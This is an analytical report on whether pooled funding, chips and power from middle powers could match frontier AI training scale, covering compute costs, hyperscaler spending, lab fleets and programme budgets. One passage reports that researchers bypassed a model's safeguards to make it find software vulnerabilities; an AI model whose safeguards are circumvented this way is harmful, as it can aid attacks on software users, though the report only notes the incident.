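# Whether pooled middle-power resources could reach frontier AI training scale

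## Middle powers, frontier models and the units of comparison

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. American companies build the strongest ones, followed by Chinese companies. Middle powers, which some authors prefer to call "bridge powers", are the many other countries that have wealth, good researchers and some computers of their own but cannot sustain development at that level alone. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed that middle powers combine their money, chips and electricity to build a frontier model.

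Whether middle powers could reach frontier AI training scale by pooling their resources depends largely on how much computing power the leaders in AI use, what it costs, how much money a group of governments could raise, how quickly anyone can build data centres, and how far the leaders in AI will have advanced by the time those are finished. Political will matters too, but it is of little use if the funding falls short by a factor of ten.

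### Why governments ask

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country without a frontier model faces a choice between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplying state gains leverage over it, because the supplier can copy sensitive data, restrict the service, withhold the newest capabilities or demand worse terms of trade. If it limits adoption to avoid these risks, it may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

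The restriction of service was still mostly hypothetical in November 2025, but it happened seven months later. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody.

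A domestic security worry triggered the controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to work with the US government on standards and releases for these models and future ones, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI had held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 at the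 government's request.

The episode did little harm. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. But it alarmed allied governments because they had so little to do with it. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written while the models were still off, called the allies collateral damage of American domestic policy. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) pointed out that the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

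Building a rival model may not be the right response. Winter-Levy and his colleagues treat pooling as one strategy among several, alongside faster adoption, bets on new technical directions and control of a chokepoint in the supply chain. Which works best depends, in their account, on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays narrow, building a frontier model would give a country little that it could not get by downloading a free one. Leicht also prefers negotiated access for as long as it can work, with a joint model as the fallback.

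Governments have so far mostly backed national companies. On 29 October 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada committed up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars of public equity to Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, alongside private investors such as Nvidia (*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). A day later, Canada and the European Union launched a partnership for "affordability, opportunity, and sovereignty" at a summit in Montréal (*Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). Canada and the EU, two of the likeliest members of any pool, are therefore already cooperating in the name of sovereignty, though the Cohere money is a national investment in a national firm.

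### The proposals

An earlier version of the joint project was modelled on Airbus, which France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, created because their separate national firms were too small to compete with Boeing. In *Airbus for AI* (August 2025), Tan, Jackson and colleagues proposed that Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and others merge their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company". They saw the middle powers' problem as one of coordination. National laboratories and subsidised firms compete for funds and prestige, and the usual outlays, perhaps 30 million dollars for a public model or 500 million for a data centre, are too small to challenge the leaders. The company would start cautiously, with four laboratories rather than twenty, and would build demand for existing open models before trying to train a leading one, at a cost they put at 2 billion dollars. In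 a shorter statement of the idea, *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan added that a shared base model would reduce duplication, so that firms and laboratories near the frontier could move up to 70 percent of their budgets for basic training to other work.

The Blueprint of November 2025 makes the bolder claim that a multinational partnership "can feasibly produce frontier AI models". Abecassis and colleagues wrote that existing, planned and reachable computers would probably suffice for this in the next few years, although "significantly more investments are probably required to keep ...". They added a row for such a partnership to the Airbus paper's comparison of national strategies, and consider it the only option that is both competitive and sovereign at a bearable cost. The Blueprint's 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher at the Mila institute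 in Quebec, and people from the University of Oxford, the Paris Peace Forum and the Technical University of Munich; Charles Martinet was the lead drafter.

The qualification matters because a government that wants protection from the next cut-off must be able to keep producing frontier models, not just produce one. The Blueprint also says that matching American or Chinese investment in the short term is neither feasible nor necessary. It cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the leaders for less money, but it describes both as performing below the frontier. The examples therefore support a weaker claim than the thesis, that a developer can get close to the frontier while spending less. The Blueprint concedes in a note that the whole plan assumes the United States will keep selling the chips.

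Leicht accepts the aim but rejects pursuing it cheaply, because he thinks a project that stops short of the frontier would fail at the one thing that justified it. He estimates that an all-out attempt would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years, and he predicts that governments will not pay for it.

### Two pools of countries

Abecassis and colleagues left membership to the founding states, but estimating resources requires a list of members. Leicht reasons most carefully about which states would join, so the core pool is his "likely cast" of the European Union, Canada and Australia. The wide pool adds the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Norway and Switzerland. Counting each of the EU's 27 members, the core pool has 29 countries and the wide pool has 34.

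Of the five additions, Leicht credits Britain with technical talent and a capable state, Japan and South Korea with economic weight and positions in the semiconductor supply chain, and Norway with good sites for data centres. He still doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they have close relations with Washington and need its security guarantees. The United States would have good reason to draw members away one at a time. It could offer a close ally large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht names Britain as the most likely to qualify. A member that leaves halfway does more damage than one that never joined, because the others have planned around its contribution. He therefore wants governments to commit most of their money, staff and sites in advance, in a form they cannot take back if they leave.

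Leicht's scheme includes Norway and Switzerland only as partners to whom the coalition would offer cooperation. The wide pool is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that the doubtful countries join and stay. Leicht would also let other countries buy guaranteed access, but without full votes. The Gulf states might join this way, though neither pool counts them.

His judgement about the core is also open to challenge. He admits that even core members might defect, and that relations with Washington can worsen quickly, as Canada's did. Another episode like the one in June 2026 could make the wide pool more realistic than it looked when he wrote.

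### Three meanings of frontier scale

Much of the disagreement about feasibility comes from people measuring different things. Developers use computing power in roughly two ways, for research and for inference. Research compute covers everything that goes into making models: experiments, failed runs, generating artificial training data, and the final training run that produces the released model. The final run includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which improves its usefulness and reasoning. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do work.

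The distinction explains why pooling is attractive. Abecassis and colleagues observe that inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, while the cost of developing a model is the same however many people use it. Ten countries that share a model pay for its development once, but they save nothing comparable on inference.

Inference and research are not cleanly separate in practice. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work inside a frontier laboratory by 2027, writing and running its code. The computing these agents use counts as inference, but it serves research, and a joint project would need a lot of it before it had any customers.

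With these terms, "reaching frontier scale" can mean any of the following:

1. carrying out one final training run as large as the leader's;
2. sustaining a research programme as large as a leading laboratory's, with all its experiments and failures, year after year;
3. matching the spending of the whole industry, including the data centres that serve its customers.

A research programme takes far more compute than a single training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, and the final runs of its released models took 9.6 percent of it. At two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings disclosed the spending, the shares were 12.3 percent (Z.ai) and 22.6 percent (MiniMax). These estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's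 share falls to about 12 percent without its video models. The shares also measure spending, and the split in actual operations may differ because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does. Even so, all three companies, which differ greatly in size and circumstances, spent most of their research compute budget on something other than final runs. A pool that could just afford the leader's final run would have somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the leader's research compute budget.

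Spending across the industry is much larger than spending on a single programme. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the cloud and data-centre companies known as hyperscalers, expect combined capital spending above 700 billion dollars in 2026. An analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institute, concluded that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that. This is surely right, but it is irrelevant to most of the proposals, since hyperscalers build for billions of users and a joint project in its early years would not. Leicht calls the comparison misleading for that reason and instead uses the planned computing capacity of one major American laboratory as his benchmark.

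He is equally critical of the opposite error. Enthusiasts often cite Chinese models whose final training runs reportedly cost a few million dollars, which compares a single run with a whole programme, while sceptics who cite hyperscaler budgets compare a programme with an industry. Read strictly, the Blueprint's thesis is about producing models, which is closest to the single run. Its remark about keeping up applies to a programme, and it disclaims any attempt to match the industry. Whether a pool succeeds could therefore depend on which of these standards is used.

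### From operations to dollars

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. To turn it into money one needs to know how many operations a chip performs in an hour. Every chip has a peak speed. For Nvidia's H100, the common unit of account, it is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision usual in training. No run keeps its chips at the peak, because they wait for data and for one another, and the fraction achieved is the utilisation. An hour has 3,600 seconds. Hence:

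chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is a convenient historical yardstick. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, puts its training at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run in the list that *Power & grid demand* reproduces. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600), so the run would take about 351 million chip-hours. At 2 dollars per H100-hour, which Epoch AI takes as the general industry price, it would cost about 700 million dollars. It would take 100,000 H100s 146 days.

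The result is accurate to within a factor of a few. Denain and Wu, who use the same formula, assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and prices of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, partly because the Chinese developers in their sample use a version of the chip with slower connections. Across those ranges, the same run costs between 600 million and 2.8 billion dollars. For Grok 4 itself, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours and 490 million dollars, based on what is known about the training of its predecessor, Grok 3. The price per hour is again almost exactly 2 dollars, so the difference comes entirely from the number of hours. To finish in that many hours, the chips would have had to sustain 57 percent of the peak speed used here. That is high, but part of the run may have used faster, lower-precision arithmetic, which could explain it.

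Developers own many kinds of processor, so their combined computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Data centres are measured by their electric power in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or about 1.26 kilowatts for each H100 while it was running. At that rate, one gigawatt supplies roughly 800,000 H100s, and newer, more efficient chips would provide more computing power from the same supply.

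Grok 4's training run was exceptionally large for only a short time. Its predecessor, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch extrapolates that about 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027.

Three test budgets of 25, 100 and 500 billion dollars, each spent over four years, illustrate what a pool could buy. The smallest would rent enough compute for about 36 training runs of Grok 4's size at 700 million dollars each, but this excludes the research behind each run. If the final run takes the same share of spending as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a year's programme built around one run of this size costs about 7.3 billion dollars, which exceeds the 6.25 billion a year that the smallest budget provides. With MiniMax's share, the programme costs 3.1 billion, about half of that annual budget.

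## What US technology companies and leading AI labs spend and own

Comparing the smallest test budget with OpenAI's 2024 accounts makes that budget look closer to sufficient than it is, because the leading companies now spend several times what OpenAI spent that year. It is less clear how much a rival would have to match. The largest published figures combine the budgets of companies that build data centres for many purposes, including model development, and total more than ten times what any one laboratory pays for the computers it uses.

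### Capital spending in 2026

Amazon spends the most. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, kept to that figure in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The budget covers robots and satellites, but most of it goes to AWS, the company's cloud business. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to a Chinese account of Jassy's call with investors (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

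Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its spending guidance in July to between 195 and 205 billion dollars and said spending would rise again in 2027. About 60 percent of this goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet spent 51.4 billion in the third quarter. To meet its plan, it would have to spend another 63 to 73 billion in the fourth, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

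Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion. According to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), the company spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their annual budgets don't line up with calendar 2026 and are easiest to see in the combined totals.

Those totals differ mainly because they cover different companies. The total for the five American hyperscalers is more than 700 billion dollars. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and expects the nine to spend 957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025. For 2027 it forecasts more than 1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. At the midpoints of their ranges, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta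 account for 560 billion of the 2026 total. That leaves just under 400 billion for Microsoft, Oracle and the four Chinese companies.

Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects analysts' forecasts, gives lower figures of 404 billion in 2025, 790 billion in 2026 and 1.2 trillion in 2027. Gerut presents these as totals for technology infrastructure but does not list the companies included, so it is unclear how much of the 167-billion gap in 2026 is Chinese spending and how much is disagreement between the forecasters. Both forecasters expect spending to grow by more than half in 2027.

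The companies' capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was minus 42.4 billion dollars over the twelve months to September. Amazon (2026) attributes this mainly to a 94.8 billion dollar increase in net purchases of property and equipment from the previous year, chiefly for AI. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and it sold 12.4 billion dollars of stock and 28.7 billion of notes. Meta's free cash flow was also slightly negative.

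So the 2027 forecasts depend on investors, who were already nervous in October, when Amazon's and Alphabet's shares fell after the companies reported results. Governments should still not count on a slump to bring the target within reach. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), and a company with obligations on that scale cannot cut back quickly.

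### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were not yet running, because a chip takes weeks or months to install after the seller books the revenue. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

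Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, twice the 16-bit speed used above to estimate the cost of Grok 4. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1.299 × 10^15, so it counts as about two thirds of an H100, while Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3. The conversion ignores memory and the connections between chips, so two fleets with the same H100-equivalent total may do different amounts of work.

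Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, or about 14 million of 20 million, by Epoch AI's count. Their share was 63 percent in early 2024. The count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and it misses some owners. Google had about 5 million, three quarters of it in processors it designed, and Meta had about 2.3 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle shared the other 7 million or so.

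Ownership is a poor guide to who develops the best models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out, whoever uses it. By that measure OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, although they run two of the largest fleets of any AI developer. To compete with these labs, a pool of middle powers would therefore need secure access to chips but would not have to own as many as a hyperscaler does. Such access is harder to get for a coalition that wants independence from the United States than for an American company.

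### Why capital spending is the wrong yardstick

Hyperscalers rent chips to other companies, supply them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run AI in their own products. Epoch AI does not know which of these uses takes the most computing power, but the evidence on individual companies shows that model development takes only part of it.

Google's cloud business used about half of the company's AI computing power in 2025, according to Alphabet's finance chief. Oracle mainly rents out its chips. Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees, are now large neural networks, and industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50 to 60 percent of the company's chips. Early that year, Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, not to generative AI.

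Amazon has the largest capital budget of these companies, but its own laboratory appears to be well behind those of Google and Meta. Much of its spending supports models that other companies develop, especially Anthropic's. Its cloud business had a $578 billion order backlog in October and had recently signed new agreements with OpenAI and Meta.

Adding OpenAI's annual computing bill to Microsoft's and Oracle's capital spending counts many of the same chips twice. The cloud companies buy equipment that lasts for several years and recover its cost from the annual bills of the labs that rent it.

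### What the laboratories use

The better measure is the computing power a laboratory can use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is xAI under its new owner, SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
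| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably in operation. If installation takes two quarters, the share is about half. The list leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories, but the five on it probably had the most computing power in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

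The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electric power of its fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chip counts in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before, and calculates how many of each type the added power could run. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of 16.3 billion dollars by the going rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

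The check is useful because the gigawatts could refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI assigns a 90 percent probability to the first reading. Under the second, the fleet would be smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 and would match the cloud bill much less closely.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. A competitor's estimate deserves some suspicion, especially since Anthropic reportedly spent 6.8 billion dollars on cloud computing in 2025, only 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. Both figures could be right if Anthropic expanded late in the year, or if the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's.

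For its Google and Meta estimates, Epoch AI had to guess how each company divides its chips. It starts with Google's operating fleet of about 3.4 million H100-equivalents and assigns DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, about 35 percent of the half that serves the cloud business and 57 percent of the other half. It assigns Meta's laboratory about half of Meta's operating fleet of 1.7 million, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges the guesswork and gives wide intervals because of it.

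### Research and inference

OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and inference in 2025. The research half cost about $8 billion and amounted to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. In 2024, research took a larger share, about $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion cloud bill. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research in total in 2025, so a government that budgeted only for computing power would cover less than half the cost of a similar research programme.

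Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. If it divided its fleet the same way, its research compute was above 600,000 H100-equivalents by December. DeepMind probably used roughly a million. Epoch AI bases the DeepMind estimate on the "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's accounts, which came to $16.8 billion in 2025. That line is mostly shared AI research, but it also includes legal and philanthropic costs. Google's computing is cheap because it designs many of its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so even half of that sum would have bought a very large fleet.

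The figures are close enough to set a target of about a million H100-equivalents, drawing about one gigawatt, which is what a leading research programme ran on at the end of 2025. This is small beside the hyperscalers' budgets, since $8 billion is about 2 percent of the $404 billion that Visible Alpha counted for technology infrastructure that year. Leicht seems right to prefer one laboratory's capacity as the benchmark.

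OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of power each by December 2026. If OpenAI used all of its additional power to run Nvidia's GB200, a recent chip that provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, its fleet would grow to between 5.5 and 6.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected a slightly larger fleet, about four times the 2025 level.

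These forecasts are consistent with the budget. Spread over a fleet that grows steadily from 1.7 million to about 6 million H100-equivalents, $50 billion is roughly $1.65 per chip-hour, close to what large customers have been paying under long contracts. If OpenAI still gives half of its computing to research, its research programme will use $25 billion of compute in 2026 and end the year with about 3 million H100-equivalents. The even split is the weakest assumption. Rapid growth in paying users could reduce the research share, or the company could decide to favour research, as it did in 2024.

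### Experiments and final runs

Denain and Wu found that final training runs' share of research compute ranged from 9.6 percent at OpenAI to 22.6 percent at MiniMax. How reliable these figures are depends on their method.

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported a year's research compute spending of $141 million and $216 million respectively when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A company spends this money some months before it releases the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in the twelve months that began one quarter later. They calculated the cost of each final run from its FLOP count, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for chip utilisation, rental price and, where the developer had published too little, the FLOP count itself. Each repetition used the same price and utilisation for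 all the models, because they reasoned that these reflect the market at the time. An error in either therefore shifts every model's estimated cost in the same direction, which is one reason the intervals are wide.

On these estimates, each of the Chinese companies spent roughly 30 million dollars on final runs, while OpenAI spent about 500 million.

Z.ai's figure covers only the fees it paid to outside providers, not the cost of its own hardware, so the true share of final runs is probably lower. The article puts utilisation during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, at 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The lower range would make final runs more expensive and raise their share. Neither detail seems large enough to make final runs a majority of the spending.

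A follower might be able to put a larger share of its money into final runs than the leaders do, because it can see which ideas worked and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies. For now a pool should plan on experiments taking most of its research compute.

### The largest data centres

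A final training run needs many chips that work closely together, so the size of each site matters as well as the size of the whole fleet. Project Rainier, the campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, was among the largest in operation at the end of 2025. It held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and its computing equipment could draw more than 600 megawatts. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents and probably served Anthropic too.

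SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, about 300,000 of them in Colossus 1. The company planned during 2026 to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million, which would need nearly 1.2 gigawatts of power if it used GB200 chips throughout.

A single final run is not enormous by these standards. At the utilisation assumed earlier, Rainier could supply the 351 million chip-hours that a run like Grok 4's needs in about a month. As recently as 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, then one of the largest known models by training compute, on 16,000 H100s. A coalition that built one site of Rainier's size would have enough compute for a 2025-scale final run, but about half of what OpenAI used for research at the end of that year.

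Renting such a site is possible but expensive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to 15 billion dollars a year, more than twice its total computing bill for 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. The market price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent by May. A pool would be a new customer bidding against companies willing to pay these prices.

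### The target

We now have figures for all three meanings of frontier scale. The 2025 figures come mostly from disclosures and reported spending. The 2026 figures are less certain because they are projections.

Data on the training runs of closed models have been scarce since early 2025, so the size of a leading final run in 2026 has to be estimated from spending. If OpenAI's final runs still take 9.6 percent of its research compute, they cost about 2.4 billion dollars in 2026. At 2 dollars per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, that pays for about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times Grok 4's total. This estimate covers all the models OpenAI releases in a year, so its largest single run would be smaller. If final runs took the same share of research compute at OpenAI as at MiniMax, they would cost 5.7 billion dollars.

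The table's industry figures cover spending by TrendForce's nine companies and chips owned by the five American hyperscalers. The chip figures assume that the hyperscalers' stock grows two- to threefold in 2026, as Epoch AI expects the global stock to, and that the new chips are as efficient as the GB200. The power figures exclude most of a site's cooling and other overheads, except the figures for final training runs, which use Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

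Spread evenly over four years, the test budgets provide 6.25, 25 and 125 billion dollars a year. The smallest could pay for a leading final training run in 2025 or 2026, but not for OpenAI's research compute, even in 2025. The middle one equals OpenAI's probable spending on research compute in 2026, which would leave nothing for staff or data. The largest is five times the middle one, but only 13 percent of what the nine companies are spending.

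| Meaning of frontier scale | Year | Money | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final run (Grok 4) | 2025 | $0.7 billion | 100,000 for 146 days | 0.13 GW |
| Final runs (OpenAI, all released models, projected) | 2026 | $2.4 billion | 340,000 for 146 days | 0.4 GW |
| Research programme (OpenAI, compute only) | 2025 | $8 billion a year | 0.9 million | about 1 GW |
| Research programme (OpenAI, compute only, projected) | 2026 | $25 billion a year | about 3 million | 2.5–3 GW |
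| Whole industry | 2025 | $465 billion a year | 14 million | about 15 GW |
| Whole industry (projected) | 2026 | $957 billion a year | 28–43 million | 27–39 GW |

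## What a frontier AI programme would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht estimates that a joint programme would cost about $500 billion over four years. The estimates differ mostly because the first two figures cover one training run and one cluster, while Leicht's covers everything a coalition would need to keep developing models.

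### One run and one cluster

The projections start from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. Training Grok 4 cost $480 million in hardware and electricity, without staff. The chips, servers and networking behind its predecessor, Grok 3, cost $3 billion to buy. Abecassis and colleagues multiply the first figure by 2.4 for each later year and the second by 1.9:

run cost = $0.48 billion × 2.4^n

cluster cost = $3 billion × 1.9^n

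where n is the number of years after 2025.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The growth rate for training-run costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024), which traced the cost of the most compute-intensive models since 2016. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is 2.0 to 3.1 times a year. Compounded over three years, that range puts the cost of a run in 2028 between $3.8 billion and $14.3 billion. The projection leaves out staff, which is an important omission because Cottier and colleagues also found that staff and chips were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

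Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are "not annual budgets", since a leading laboratory may carry out several such projects a year, and they repeat Epoch AI's warning to treat the numbers with caution. They also list forecasts well above their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, put runs at $1 billion to $10 billion by 2028 and clusters at ten times as much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, Epoch AI's study of 500 AI supercomputers suggested that a single site could cost $200 billion within a few years.

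The cost projection for clusters already looks too low. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that takes 1.25 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the hardware for one gigawatt at $30 billion, so the equipment in Colossus 2 would have cost roughly $37 billion, compared with the $5.7 billion projected for 2026.

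The projection for runs has held up better, as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell. The most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, as charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, but developers now publish too little for the database to be conclusive. If OpenAI's final runs in 2026 cost about $2.4 billion in total, as its likely research budget implies, a leading run at $1.1 billion is plausible. A run at Amodei's $5 billion to $10 billion would take between a fifth and two fifths of that research budget.

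The growth rate is less certain than the figure for 2026. Epoch AI finds that training costs are now rising 3.5 times a year. This fits its findings that training compute grows fivefold a year and that each dollar spent on chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, which together imply that costs should rise about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Starting from the same $480 million, a rate of 3.5 puts the cost of a 2028 run at $20.6 billion, which is three times the published projection and coincidentally equal to the projected price of the cluster. A run should cost much less than its cluster, because the chips outlast the run. Either training costs will rise more slowly than 3.5 times a year or clusters will cost far more than $20.6 billion, and Colossus 2 suggests that clusters will cost more.

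### The items in a four-year programme

Leicht builds his estimate from separate items, which add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips (the Nvidia generation after the H100) in 5–6 GW of data centres |
| Political compensation at home | 80 | Lower energy bills, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
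| Staff | 65 | Founders, senior researchers and about 3,000 technical staff |
| Early compute | 25 | Rented chips and requisitioned public supercomputers |
| Existing firms | 25 | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI developers |
| Energy and grid | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and power plants |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

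He admits that all of these figures are guesses. He calls the total a rough approximation, says he is no expert on chips and data centres and that those numbers "might be off by a lot", and gives his staff figures only to justify the order of magnitude.

The largest item, at $275 billion to $300 billion, is based on Leicht's benchmark, the computing capacity that one major American laboratory had planned by June 2026. The same benchmark would give a larger number if applied a few months later. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus shows commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These sums are not directly comparable with Leicht's item,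 because they cover serving customers as well as research, and some of Anthropic's contracts run for up to twenty years. But they are so much larger that the laboratories' research share alone could match it.

Leicht's staff costs total $62.5 billion, which he rounds up. Seven founders would share $2.5 billion. About 150 senior researchers would each receive $5 million to $8 million a year. Leicht puts this at $10 billion over four years, but his pay range gives only $3 billion to $4.8 billion. The 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion, or $3.3 million per person per year. A one-off payment of $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they forfeit by leaving an American laboratory.

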